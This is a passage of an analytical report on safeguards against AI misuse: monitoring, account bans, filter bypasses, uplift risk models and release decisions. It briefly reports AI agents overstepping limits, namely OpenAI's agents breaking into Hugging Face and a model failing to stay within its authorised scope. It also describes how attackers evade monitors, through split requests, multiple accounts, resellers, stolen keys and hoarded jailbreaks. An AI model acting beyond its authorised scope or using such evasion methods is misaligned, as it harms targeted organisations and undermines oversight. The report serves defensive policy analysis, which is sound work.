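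A flag also leads to detection only if someone reads the request and recognises what it is for. If reviewers recognise one flagged request in ten, a 5% chance of a flag becomes a 0.5% chance of detection. Across 100 independent requests, the chance of at least one flag is 99.4%, but the chance of at least one detection is 39%.

Detection must also come before the harm. If each request has a 5% chance of being flagged, half of attackers would be flagged by their 14th request. But if review takes two days and the attacker asks everything in one afternoon, the ban comes after the last answer. A biological attack requires laboratory work, which gives the police time to act on a referral, but a cyberattack may be over by then. Greenblatt suggests suspending users with many flagged requests until a person has checked the requests, which would also lock out innocent users whenever reviewers fell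 behind.

### Harmless requests that add up

Some harmful projects contain no single request that would look dangerous to a monitor judging one message at a time. To measure how much this matters, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, wrote 50 hard biology questions that well-guarded models refuse and weak models get wrong. GPT-5 answered about 1% of them correctly when asked outright. When the researchers spread each question over several innocent-looking requests, they got about half right, though some of that was luck because the questions were multiple choice.

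A standard detector that looked at single requests could barely tell these requests from harmless ones. Given one of each, it ranked the harmful one as more suspicious 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Training it on this kind of request raised the figure to 76%.

Brown and colleagues propose a defence that judges a user's requests together instead of one at a time. It keeps up to 30 of the most suspicious requests from each user's whole history and gives them to a classifier, since a request that reveals little alone may reveal more alongside the others. Adding this history improved a larger classifier from 71% to 86%, but a smaller one only from 76% to 79%. False alarms rose sharply when harmful requests were a small part of what a user sent. The users were also simulated and sent at most 400 requests each, so the results are weak evidence of how the defence would work for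 a scientist who uses a model all day for years.

All of this assumes that the developer knows which requests come from the same person. Suppose an attacker spreads 100 requests evenly over ten accounts, and the monitor has a 5% chance of flagging each request. It will almost certainly flag at least one account, but on average it will flag only four, and the other six will finish their requests. If an identity check ties all ten accounts to one person, the developer can close them all after the first confirmed flag. Monitoring a user's history is therefore much more useful when accounts are hard to get.

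### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the attacks succeeded. Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the important steps.

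Each task looked legitimate on its own, and the operators passed the work off as defensive security testing. The sustained activity eventually triggered detection. Over the next ten days Anthropic traced the extent of the operation, banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations where appropriate and worked with the authorities.

Monitoring over time caught this campaign, but only after the group had broken into some of its targets. At its peak the campaign made thousands of requests, often several per second. (Anthropic's announcement first said thousands per second, which the company corrected the next day.) At two requests a second, an attacker makes 100 in under a minute, so human review can limit such a campaign but can hardly prevent it. Anthropic has since been prototyping systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

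Anthropic could observe what the accounts did and confirm some of the break-ins. It inferred with "high confidence" that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible, but published no evidence that outsiders could check. The purpose was almost certainly hostile, because the operators were stealing data from real organisations.

### Five biology cases

Purpose was much harder to judge in the five biology cases that Anthropic disclosed in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026). The report withholds the names of the researchers, their institutions and their countries.

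| Research | What the filter did | What Anthropic found or did about the account |
|---|---|---|
| Increasing the transmissibility and immune evasion of chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus | Blocked a request for help with a grant application in May 2026, which prompted an investigation | Found a platform serving dozens of researchers from blocked regions; banned its accounts in May |
| Adapting avian influenza to mammals | Kept the researcher on Anthropic's weakest models for weeks | Discovered in May 2026 that the researcher was hiding their location |
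| Immune evasion in orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox | Didn't block it; Opus 5 drafted a full grant application in about an hour | Traced logins to a network it had already banned; the account was a reseller's, with more than a dozen customers |
| Designing molecules from venom toxins, with medicines as the stated aim | Largely didn't intervene | Banned the account in May 2026 for evading regional restrictions |
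| Redesigning toxins for a national research programme | Largely didn't intervene | Banned the account in May 2026, also under the regional rules |

Anthropic designed the filter to keep known catastrophic weapons out of novices' reach, so it blocked the chikungunya request and let the toxin work through. In the last three cases, the useful evidence was about the account, either a false location or a login shared with known offenders. Anthropic could enforce its regional rules without deciding what the toxins were for.

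Anthropic knew what the users had asked and that they had concealed their locations. In the chikungunya case, it also knew that the grant application listed a military research institute as the site of the work, and it inferred from later documents that the research had gone beyond a funding proposal. In the influenza case, it inferred from the data labels that the group probably had the virus itself, and it estimated that Claude's help was mostly clerical. Anthropic did not claim to know that anyone intended harm.

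*Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* (Volz, 2026) reports an interview in which Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, also said the company doesn't know whether the chikungunya research was meant for a weapon. Andrew Weber, a former American defence official who reviewed the findings before publication, called them "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading models. He may turn out to be right, but his description goes well beyond what Anthropic established. The company examined 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

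A developer can close an account on suspicion, and Anthropic did so because missing a real weapons project could be disastrous. Greenblatt's plan also relies on the fear of prosecution, which should deter a lone domestic attacker but does little to deter a scientist abroad whose own government is funding the research.

### Who gets past a ban

David Stiefel of the Nuclear Threat Initiative thinks the most encouraging part of these cases is that Anthropic detected and disrupted them. The chikungunya case is less encouraging than that suggests, because the platform's operator was back within days and within weeks was working from consumer subscriptions under new identities. The operator also made the platform send biology questions to other companies' more permissive models. When a user moves to a competitor this way, the first developer can no longer monitor them.

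A passport check would stop some of this, but it identifies only the person who takes it. If that person is a reseller, the researchers behind the account stay unknown. A thief can skip the check by using a stolen access key. In a cybercrime case, Anthropic found attackers using one victim's key for about three weeks, and any identity check on that key would have led to the victim. Large organisations can also replace accounts in bulk. Anthropic says that Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, used nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities and switched to a second pool when Anthropic banned them. That campaign did not involve weapons, but it shows that a single ban does little to hinder a well-funded group.

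Anthropic has studied 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. That figure doesn't show how many people the bans stopped or how many attackers the company never noticed. Identity checks and bans probably work best against a novice with one passport, one bank card and no organisation behind them. Filters also help most against such novices, so the two kinds of protection overlap more than a developer would like.

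### Models on the user's own hardware

Monitoring, account bans and identity checks don't work on a model that the attacker has downloaded, because none of the attacker's requests can be flagged. Greenblatt says his safeguards don't help at all with open models. Only the removal of biology from the training data would survive a download, and someone with the removed material and enough skill might train it back in. Until other defences were strong enough, Greenblatt would not let a model become open if it made biological weapons substantially easier to build.

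Some users already combine a hosted model with one they run themselves. In one of Anthropic's conventional weapons cases, a China-based developer of targeting software ran a model on an internal network alongside Claude. Anthropic could ban the developer's accounts but could do nothing about the other model.

### The privacy cost

Monitoring works better the more of its users' requests a developer keeps and reads. Brown and colleagues' defence needs a record of each user's most suspicious requests, and human reviewers need to see what people wrote. Many customers have good reasons to object, such as protecting patients' records or unpublished research. Some pay for "zero data retention", under which the provider doesn't store their requests. The chikungunya platform used such a service to hide what its customers were asking, and they continued to reach Claude through partners after the bans.

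Anthropic concludes that safe access to advanced biology requires retaining some data and gathering evidence about users and their institutions, and it favours programmes for trusted users. Greenblatt's proposal at Redwood Research goes further. He would remove some personal details before review, but he thinks developers should tell people that what they send to a powerful model isn't private, much as an email to a contractor isn't.

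Most of this burden would fall on innocent people. If reviewers read the most suspicious 0.1% of requests, and every harmless request were equally likely to be among them, a biologist who made 100 harmless requests would have about a 10% chance of a stranger reading at least one. The chance would be higher for people who study dangerous pathogens for a living, because their ordinary questions are the most likely to look suspicious.

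## Turning capability and bypass difficulty into one risk estimate

Tests of an unfiltered model give scores and success rates, while tests of its filters give the hours of work needed to bypass them. A developer who has both still doesn't know how large the risk is, because the results are in different units. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is below a stated level. In April 2025, Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind described two kinds in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. In an "inability" case, the developer argues that the model can't do the harm at all. In a "red teamed" case, the developer accepts that it can, and uses the results of attacks on the safeguards to argue that they are good enough. Red teams could already measure how hard a dangerous capability was to reach, but Shah and colleagues thought that relating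 this difficulty to overall risk needed more research.

A month later, Clymer and colleagues proposed doing this by converting everything into time. An attacker will spend only so long on a project before giving up. A capable model lets them get further in that time, and getting past a filter uses up some of it.

### How the uplift model works

The expected damage from one kind of attack in a year is the number of attempts, times the average chance that an attempt succeeds, times the damage each success does. In symbols,

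R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts a year, D is the damage per success, p(t) is the chance of success for someone who spends time t, and f(t) describes how many attackers spend that long. The integral weights each chance of success by the share of attackers it applies to.

Clymer and colleagues use three versions of p(t). One is for a world without the AI assistant (p_none), one is for the unfiltered model (p_pre), and one is for the model with its safeguards (p_post). The uplift is the difference between the risk with the safeguarded model and the risk without any:

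U = R_post − R_none = a × D × ∫ [p_post(t) − p_none(t)] f(t) dt

(In print, their formula for R_none contains p_pre. This must be a slip, because they define R_none as the risk when nobody deploys the assistant.)

The filters come in through p_post, which they define by

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Here r is the number of requests the attacker has got answered, Q is how many they would make per day with an unfiltered model, and E(r) is the total time they have spent evading safeguards to get those answers. Suppose someone makes 3 requests a day and needs 90 answers. The unfiltered model would take them 30 days. If evading the filters takes another 30 days, they have the same chance of success after 60 days as they would have had after 30 without the filters. In this risk model, the filter only delays the attacker, without making any answer worse or a project impossible. It prevents an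 attack when the delay makes the attacker give up.

Experts on the threat have to estimate a, D, f(t) and p_none. They also estimate p_pre and Q, with help from capability tests on the unfiltered model. E(r) comes from a red team. The developer gives the team a set of requests that represents a whole project and records how many each member has got answered over time. When it would have banned a tester, it tells them but lets them continue, because a real ban would mostly waste their time. It then adds to their recorded time however long a real attacker would need to get a new account, which another team measures by trying to get past the identity checks.

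### A worked example

Suppose ten people a year attempt some kind of attack. Six spend one month on it, three spend six months and one spends a year. All the figures here are invented.

| | Chance after 1 month | After 6 months | After 12 months | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0 | 0.1% | 1% | 0.013 |
| Unfiltered model | 0.1% | 2% | 5% | 0.116 |
| Filters double the time needed | 0.02% | 0.6% | 2% | 0.039 |

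The unfiltered model leads to an expected 10 × (0.6 × 0.1% + 0.3 × 2% + 0.1 × 5%) = 0.116 successes a year, or about one every nine years. Its uplift is 0.116 − 0.013 = 0.103 successes a year. If filters double the time needed, someone who spends a year gets only as far as they would in six months with the unfiltered model, so their chance of success is 2% instead of 5%. The filters reduce the uplift by about 75%, to 0.026 successes a year.

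Multiplying by D gives the expected damage. If each success would kill 10,000 people, the unfiltered model adds about 1,030 expected deaths a year and the filtered one about 260. A developer that had set its limit at 300 expected deaths a year could release the model with these filters but not without them.

Most attackers give up after a month, but they account for only about 6% of the unfiltered model's uplift. A filter that stopped all of them and nobody else would hardly change the estimate. More than half of the uplift comes from those who spend six months.

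### What a cheap bypass does to the estimate

Filters double the time needed only if the attacker has to work to get past them for each new answer, which is roughly the case with narrow bypasses. An attacker with a universal bypass has to do this only once. We can estimate how much difference this makes by assuming a working month of 160 hours and drawing straight lines between the known points on the unfiltered model's curve.

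| What evading the filters costs each attacker | Share of the uplift removed |
|---|---|
| As much time again as the project itself | 75% |
| 40 hours, repeated every month | 37% |
| 40 hours, once | 7% |
| 10 hours, once | 2% |

This model therefore supports Oliver Habryka's claim that ten hours of bypass work would hardly inconvenience a serious attacker. For filters to remove even half of the uplift, a one-off bypass would have to take each attacker between two and three months. The bypass times that testers publish for specialists are mostly in hours.

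The same 40 hours matter about five times as much if the attacker has to spend them again every month. So finding and patching bypasses quickly may reduce risk more than making the first bypass somewhat harder, as long as the next bypass takes just as long to find. But someone who copies a working method from the internet spends almost no time on it, so the one-off rows overstate the filter's protection in that case.

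If the unfiltered model adds nothing to the baseline, p_pre equals p_none and the uplift is zero, however easy the bypass is. The formula has a small flaw when filters are very strong. If evading them multiplied the time needed by ten, an attacker with a year to spend would get only as far as they would in five weeks with the unfiltered model, and their chance of success would be well below the 1% they would have had with no AI. The formula would then treat the attacker's wasted time as a reduction in risk. A sensible attacker would stop using the model, so p_post should be no lower than p_none.

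### When the filters suddenly fail

A red team's estimate of E(r) can suddenly become outdated. Once a model is public, far more people look for ways around its filters, and someone may post a universal bypass. Clymer and colleagues simulated this with attackers who start projects at random times and progress slowly while the filters work. On a chosen day, the filters fail completely, and each attacker keeps their progress and continues at the speed the unfiltered model allows.

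Someone in the worked example has six months to spend, and the filters double the time they need. After three months, they have made as much progress as they would have made in six weeks with the unfiltered model. If the filters then fail, they can work at the unfiltered speed for the remaining three months. Their overall chance of success is about 1.3%, compared with 0.6% if the filters had held.

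Because projects take months, the risk rises gradually after the failure and then levels off. With Clymer and colleagues' example settings, it crossed the developer's limit three months after the bypass appeared. Their hypothetical developer promises to bring the risk back down within one month of spotting a problem, by fixing the filters or, in an extreme case, restricting access.

The margin is smaller than it looks because the three months start when the bypass appears, while the one month starts when the developer learns of it. That leaves the developer about two months to find out. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, argue that companies can usually fix a bypass once they know of it, but researchers who find one lack a safe and reliable way to report it. A fix also can't take back answers that attackers have already saved.

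The simulation makes three assumptions of its own. The first is that the model behaves like the unfiltered version once its filters fail. This is cautious, but only slightly so for a strong model, since Zhu and colleagues found that the best bypass barely reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy on question tests. The second is that an attacker's progress depends only on how far they have got and which model they have. Someone with a list of questions that the filters had refused might progress faster than this assumes, because after a bypass they could get them all answered in an afternoon. The third is that the bypass doesn't change how many people try or when they start, which seems doubtful if it makes the news.

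### Harms that are faster than the response

The rise is gradual only if the attack is slow. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that a one-month response is too slow if a universal bypass lets someone cause large-scale harm within days, and they leave such threats as an open problem.

Many cyberattacks fall into this category. In OpenAI's laboratory test, Astra needed 41 hours to produce a working attack on the official release of a browser. An attacker who could do the same after a bypass would finish in the first week of the developer's month. The large number of attempts adds to the risk. At ten attempts a year, a month without filters would contain fewer than one new attempt on average, but cybercriminals make vastly more.

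The model also excludes such cases by defining an "attempt" as a project on which a novice spends more than two weeks, so a weekend's work doesn't count. For fast harms, a developer has to argue that the filters won't fail, because it can't rely on responding in time. A red team's failure to find a bypass doesn't establish that the filters will hold.

Harms that need only a few answers cause the same difficulty, since E(r) for a small r may be an hour or two. Harms with many different routes also cause it, because no set of test requests will represent them all. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing harmful requests that are especially close to harmless ones. If attackers can't get those answered, they probably can't get the rest answered either, though the developer would need evidence for that.

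### The argument a developer would make

The uplift model is one part of a larger safety case. Its top-level claim is that the assistant doesn't increase a class of risks, such as biological misuse by novices, above a threshold T. The argument for it goes as follows:

- The assistant can raise the risk above T only by helping novices along one particular route to harm.
- Along that route, the risk stays below T as long as the developer keeps its safeguards and follows its policies.
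  - The developer brings the risk back down within a month of seeing it rise towards T.
  - Its tests give a cautious upper estimate of the risk one month ahead, even if the filters fail in the meantime.
  - That estimate is currently below T.
- The safeguards will stay in place for as long as the model is available.

This structure lets critics say which line they reject, since each can be wrong separately. For example, someone who believes that skilled groups are the main danger would reject the first line, and red-teaming would not resolve that objection.

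The claim that the tests are cautious needs the most support. The red team must be more competent than the attackers on average, have at least the same resources, and want to succeed. Clymer and colleagues would pay testers large sums for successful attacks and bar them from owning the company's shares, because a shareholder gains if the model passes. Testers may take the requests in any order, including easiest first, which a real attacker couldn't do. They also keep working after release, searching the internet and black markets for bypasses as an attacker would.

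The model must also behave in tests as it will in use. As part of their evidence for this, Clymer and colleagues say that the assistant can't cause large-scale harm autonomously. That was a fair description of the assistant they had in mind in 2025, but a developer couldn't assume it of a model at OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyber.

In the outline, "expert assessment" is the only evidence for the figures that go into the uplift model and for the claim that its assumptions err on the side of caution. Clymer and colleagues call it a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, but think an uncertain model is generally better than none. The AI Security Institute, several of whose staff worked on the paper, describes it in *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* as one way, though not the only one, to get from test results to release decisions.

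### Testing the assumptions

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the uplift model. They admit that some are false, but say a developer can choose the inputs so that each error overstates the risk.

The assumption that the number of attempts is fixed is probably the least realistic, because people may attempt an attack only once they think a model can get them through it. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) modelled nine kinds of cyberattack and let AI change the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the chance of success and the damage. All four contributed to the rise in risk, and none was the main cause across the nine. In the worked example, suppose that the filters stay as strong as before but the filtered model draws in ten extra attackers a year, each as patient as the others. Expected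 successes become 0.078, and the uplift rises from 0.026 to 0.065. That is about 650 expected deaths a year, more than twice the limit of 300.

The uplift model assumes that the assistant changes only the attacker's time, but the assistant might also save the attacker money, help them avoid the police or increase the damage. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) estimates that AI which coaches lone attackers in laboratory work and planning would lead to about 14,000 expected deaths a year. His estimate rises to 50,000 if AI also helps them find more dangerous viruses. An uplift model with a fixed D would leave out that increase.

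The estimate assumes that attempts are independent, but expected successes add up the same way even if the attempts are linked. The main problem is that one attacker's discovery can raise everyone else's chance of success, as happens when a bypass spreads.

A sensible attacker would plan around the filters, and could ask the filtered model only for what it gives freely and get the rest from an open-weight model or a textbook. A risk estimate misses this if it assumes attackers make the same requests, in the same order, as they would to an unfiltered model. Letting testers start with the easiest requests partly corrects for this, but testers who have to get all their answers from one model won't find the easiest combination of sources.

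Clymer and colleagues suggest assuming that attackers benefit from only three requests a day. That is plausible for someone working at a laboratory bench between questions, but far too low for an AI agent. The espionage group that Anthropic caught in 2025 often made several requests per second.

Success takes at least two weeks. For a novice growing a virus this is safe to assume, and for cyberattacks it isn't.

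A developer could respond by choosing a pessimistic value for every input, but the effects of these choices multiply. Doubling each of the estimates for the number of attempts, the chance of success with the model, and the damage makes the estimated risk eight times as high. Clymer and colleagues worry about this kind of "crying wolf", since people will soon ignore a risk model if its estimates make every release look too dangerous.

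The safety case also depends on the red team being a fair stand-in for real attackers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cautions that finding no problems doesn't mean the risks are low. Shah and colleagues would compensate by giving the red team advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards or a weakened version of them. This helps, but a red team that outperforms the average novice isn't enough if that novice can download the best attacker's method. Searching the internet and black markets for bypasses after release therefore probably matters more than the testers' credentials.

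### Saving a bypass for a stronger model

Even a red team that watches every forum will miss a bypass that an attacker is keeping secret for later use. In computer security, it is fairly common for attackers to collect unreported software flaws, a practice called *zero-day* hoarding. The blog post *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* applies this idea to filters with a simple model.

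An attacker has found a strong bypass and can use it today or wait Δ months for a more capable model. Waiting is risky, because the developer may fix the weakness in the meantime. If the bypass has a half-life of h months, the chance that it still works is 2^(−Δ/h). Waiting also pays, because a better model does more for the attacker. If capability doubles every τ months and each doubling adds the same amount of value, a working bypass is worth 1 + Δ/τ times as much after the wait. The expected value of waiting is the product,

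2^(−Δ/h) × (1 + Δ/τ)

and it is highest when

Δ = h/ln 2 − τ

or at zero if this is negative. The post takes τ to be about 4.3 months, from measurements by METR, a research organisation that tracks the length of the tasks AI models can complete.

| Half-life of the bypass | Best time to wait | Expected value compared with using it now |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | None | The same |
| 6 months | 4.4 months | 1.2 times |
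| 12 months | 13 months | 1.9 times |

Saving a bypass for later breaks even if its half-life is about three months. If the half-life is shorter, an attacker should use the bypass at once, so quick patching removes the reason to hoard. Ordinary software flaws survive for an estimated median of about five years, but developers replace their models and classifiers so often that few bypasses can last nearly that long.

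The post gives no evidence that anyone is hoarding bypasses, though its author thinks it reasonably likely that some well-funded groups are. Its author also acknowledges that the assumption about value is rough. For someone planning a mass-casualty attack, a model that can't quite help may be worth nothing and the next one a great deal, which would make waiting more attractive than it appears in the table. But such a person might be too impatient, or too afraid of arrest, to wait a year.

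If some attackers do wait, a developer who estimates E(r) from the attacks it has seen will set it too high. The error would matter most when a stronger model comes out, because saved bypasses would be ready that day and the people waiting for the model may all start at once. The simulation instead spreads their attempts evenly over the year. A developer could allow for this by running the sudden-failure simulation from the day of release with a burst of attempts at the start.

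### Progress since 2025

Righetti, of the research organisation GovAI, has since estimated the risk that a lone attacker starts an epidemic. He multiplied estimates of how many people have a given level of training, how many of them could make a virus, how many would try, how many the authorities would stop, how often an attack would cause an epidemic and how many people it would kill. He estimates that if AI coaching let another 10% of science graduates make a virus as complex as influenza and also helped them plan the attack, the yearly chance of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to about 1%. His 90% range for the second figure is 0.15% to 13%, so its lower end matches his central estimate without AI.

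In Righetti's model, the number of people able to make a virus rises about elevenfold, but the risk rises only sevenfold, because most of the newly capable people are less likely to try than the specialists who already could. Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* expected an even weaker link between capability and risk. They associated a fivefold uplift in a repeat of the laboratory trial with only a doubling of the chance of a human-caused outbreak. If they are right, a developer that assumed risk rises in proportion to laboratory uplift would overestimate the danger considerably.

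Righetti's estimates leave out safeguards, but an earlier survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, included them. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. That rose to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, and fell to 0.4% with protections in place. The protections would therefore remove about 89% of the added risk. But the experts were judging a package of closed model weights, measures against bypasses and compulsory screening of DNA orders, so nobody can tell from their answers how much the filters contributed. The survey also treated the measures as either present or absent, with no figure for how many hours a bypass takes.

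In cybersecurity, Murray and colleagues found that 2025 AI increased the estimated risk in seven of their nine scenarios, assuming that attackers could access it. They advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to including safeguards. It multiplies the number of attacks by the chance of success and the harm per success, then scales the AI's contribution by an "exposure" factor. This factor is 1 for a model that anyone can use through the developer's service, lower for restricted access, and possibly higher for open weights.

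Anterola and colleagues' central estimate is that exposure would have to fall to about 1.5% of the public level to keep the added cyber harm below $1 billion a year. This implies that public access would add about $67 billion a year. The filters in the worked example double the time needed but leave 25% of the uplift in place, so they would miss this target by a wide margin. However, the inputs are illustrations the researchers chose, and the target moves in proportion to their estimate of all cybercrime damage, for which their source gives a range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. They judged the evidence in biology too thin to support any number.

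They also don't derive the exposure factor from bypass times. To estimate that factor, an auditor would need to know how often identity checks accept the wrong people, how often attackers evade monitoring, how well the filters resist bypasses, how often thieves take over accounts, how secure the model's weights are and how easily someone can buy access through a third party. Red teams have measured bypass resistance far more thoroughly than anyone has publicly measured the rest. A developer would need all of these measurements to support a claim that it had cut exposure to 1.5%.

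## Deciding whether and how to release a model

Nobody can yet estimate a model's risk precisely enough to base a release decision on the estimate alone. In *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, Schuett, Williams and colleagues advised NIST, the American standards agency, against deciding releases by comparing a risk estimate with a risk limit. They suggested that its guidance also cover capability thresholds. A developer that uses capability thresholds still has to justify each release. It can argue that the model can't cause the harm, or that it could but the safeguards will prevent it.

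### What each argument needs

A developer can argue that a model is unable to help cause a catastrophe, and the strength of its filters doesn't affect this argument. It requires tests of the unfiltered model, with good tools and skilled prompting, and an account of how the tested abilities could lead to harm. If the developer instead argues that the safeguards are sufficient, it accepts that the model is dangerous without them. It then needs a red team's attacks on the finished product, evidence that monitoring and bans work, and some reason to think that real attackers won't do much better than the testers.

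Shah and colleagues treat tests of a model's capability and tests of its safeguards as versions of one experiment, in which testers try to misuse the model without doing real harm and see how far they get. The testers turn the safeguards off to measure capability and leave them on to measure protection.

An argument from inability usually weakens gradually, as users find better prompts and build better tools, while an argument from safeguards can fail within hours if someone posts a universal bypass. Periodic retests are therefore enough for a developer that relies on inability, but one that relies on safeguards has to keep watching for bypasses and be ready to act. Safeguards also block some harmless requests, which is a good reason not to rely on them earlier than necessary.

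### Leaving a margin below the threshold

A model that scores just under a threshold on release day may be over it six months later, although nobody has changed its weights. Suppose that experts consider a model dangerous once it scores 60% on some test, and a new model scores 50%. Better prompts and tools might add 7 points before the next test, and the testers might have missed 5 points through poor elicitation. The model could then really be capable of 62%, so the developer can't rely on inability. It could if the model had scored 40%. (The numbers are invented.)

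Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which governs Google DeepMind's models, includes a margin of this kind. Google sets "alert thresholds" to warn that a model might reach a dangerous level before the next full assessment. When a model sets off an alert, Google examines it more closely and may move the threshold if the model turns out to be far from dangerous.

The right size for the margin is hard to determine. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company used to specify a sixfold buffer. In October 2024 it switched to informal estimates of how further research would improve a model's performance, because it thought the science wasn't mature enough to justify a precise figure. Any margin also depends on fairly steady progress. Shah and colleagues explicitly assume that abilities won't jump suddenly while computing power and research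 effort grow gradually. If a new technique suddenly made existing models much better at hacking, a margin based on past improvements would be too small.

A developer has to start relying on safeguards once the score plus the margin reaches the threshold, even if nobody has shown that the model is dangerous, as Anthropic did in May 2025. Preparation has to begin much earlier, because no company can build classifiers, monitoring and a programme for vetted users within a week of a worrying test result.

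### A decision table

The table below combines capability with the difficulty of a bypass. It is a synthesis that no developer or regulator has adopted. It applies to models that run on the developer's own computers and assumes that the developer monitors accounts. The times show how long skilled testers need to find a universal bypass in the dangerous subject.

| Capability of the unfiltered model | Bypass takes minutes | Bypass takes hours to days | Bypass takes months |
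|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly below the threshold | General release; repair the filters before a stronger model arrives | General release | General release; loosen the filters if they block much harmless work |
| Cannot be ruled out | Stronger filters before any general release | General release if the developer patches bypasses quickly; otherwise vetted users only | General release |
| Above the threshold | No release | Vetted users only | General release, with continued attacks by a red team |

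A model clearly below the threshold can go to everyone, however weak its filters, because a bypass gives attackers almost nothing.

If the developer can't rule out a dangerous capability, withholding the model would certainly deprive the public of something useful but might not prevent any harm. Filters that can be bypassed within minutes are still too weak, since even someone acting on impulse might get past them, but improving them is usually better than withholding the model. If the filters hold for months, a general release is reasonable, because the danger is uncertain and few attackers would persist that long.

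The decision is harder when a bypass takes hours or days. In the worked example of attackers with limited time, a 40-hour bypass removed 7% of the uplift if each attacker had to do the work once, and 37% if patches forced them to repeat it every month. A general release therefore makes sense only if the developer patches quickly. Patching helps much less against cyberattacks, which may be over before the patch arrives, so where those are the concern, only vetted users should get access. This is the most debatable cell in the table, and someone who thinks the model is probably dangerous would restrict it in biology too.

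For a model above the threshold, filters that can be bypassed within days leave most of the uplift in place, so the developer has to control who uses the model. If the filters can be bypassed within minutes, the developer has to rely entirely on vetting users, and anyone who steals a vetted user's access key effectively gets the unfiltered model. The developer might still let a few organisations use such a model under supervision, but that is closer to testing than to release.

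In the worked example, filters that took each attacker two to three months to bypass removed about half of the uplift. A general release is then defensible if the remaining half is within the developer's limit. But this protection lasts only while each attacker has to find their own bypass. Once someone posts one that works, the model belongs in the "minutes" column until the developer blocks that bypass.

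### How OpenAI released Astra

OpenAI places GPT-6 Astra at its Critical level for cybersecurity, which is above the threshold in the table. OpenAI began releasing the model on September 3, 2026, first to selected organisations, with paying ChatGPT customers to follow within days. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers can use the model's full cyber abilities.

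This is a general release of the model combined with a vetted release of its most dangerous ability. That is sensible if the filters are strong, but the public version presumably still has the ability, so a bypass could expose it. The AI Security Institute's specialists needed six hours to find a universal bypass of the cyber filters on GPT-5.5, an earlier model. If Astra's filters are no stronger, the table would restrict the whole model to vetted users, which is stricter than what OpenAI did. OpenAI could reply that it also relies on account checks and monitoring, and that withholding the model would deprive millions of people of a useful product to guard against the few who would misuse it.

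Astra also needed stronger safeguards during development. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave two reasons for strengthening them, Astra's abilities and an incident in July in which OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused two weeks of training meant to prepare models for release and was keeping its largest planned training run of that kind on hold. Many research jobs involving Astra also had to wait until they met a tougher security standard. According to The Next Web, the new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power a training run needs.

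OpenAI later decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, saying it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. A filter against malicious users can't solve that problem, so even a model that does well in the table may be unfit for release.

### Which developers specify a bypass difficulty

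Only Anthropic's policy has anything like a minimum difficulty, and it doesn't express it in hours.

| Developer | Latest version found | Standard for safeguards | Minimum bypass difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 3.4, July 2026 | Difficult to "reliably, sustainably circumvent" | Classifiers at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers |
| OpenAI | 2, April 2025; OpenAI is rewriting it | "Sufficiently minimize" the risk | None |
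| Google | 3.1, April 2026 | Remaining risk at an "acceptable level" | None |

Anthropic's minimum applies to known chemical and biological weapons. Its requirement that a filter be "at least as robust" is less exact than it sounds, because it depends on which version the filter is compared with. Nobody found a universal bypass of the prototype, but someone found one for its more practical successor within about a week, so a filter would have to be much stronger to match the prototype than to match the successor.

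For novel weapons, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry adopt a higher standard, under which even well-resourced groups would be unlikely to bypass a model's protections reliably. Anthropic itself promises only to apply protections of the existing strength to more subjects. It says it expects to meet its recommendation for known weapons, but doesn't say so for novel ones. Its policy has no threshold for cyberattacks.

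OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced stronger requirements for what it means to "sufficiently minimize" a risk. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, the company also promised to publish Safeguards Reports with each new model, describing its protections and how well they work. Outsiders can use these reports to criticise a decision, but OpenAI still decides what is sufficient. Its newer proposal for the whole industry has the same gap. Every developer would have to demonstrate "sufficient" safeguards before passing each capability threshold, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*.

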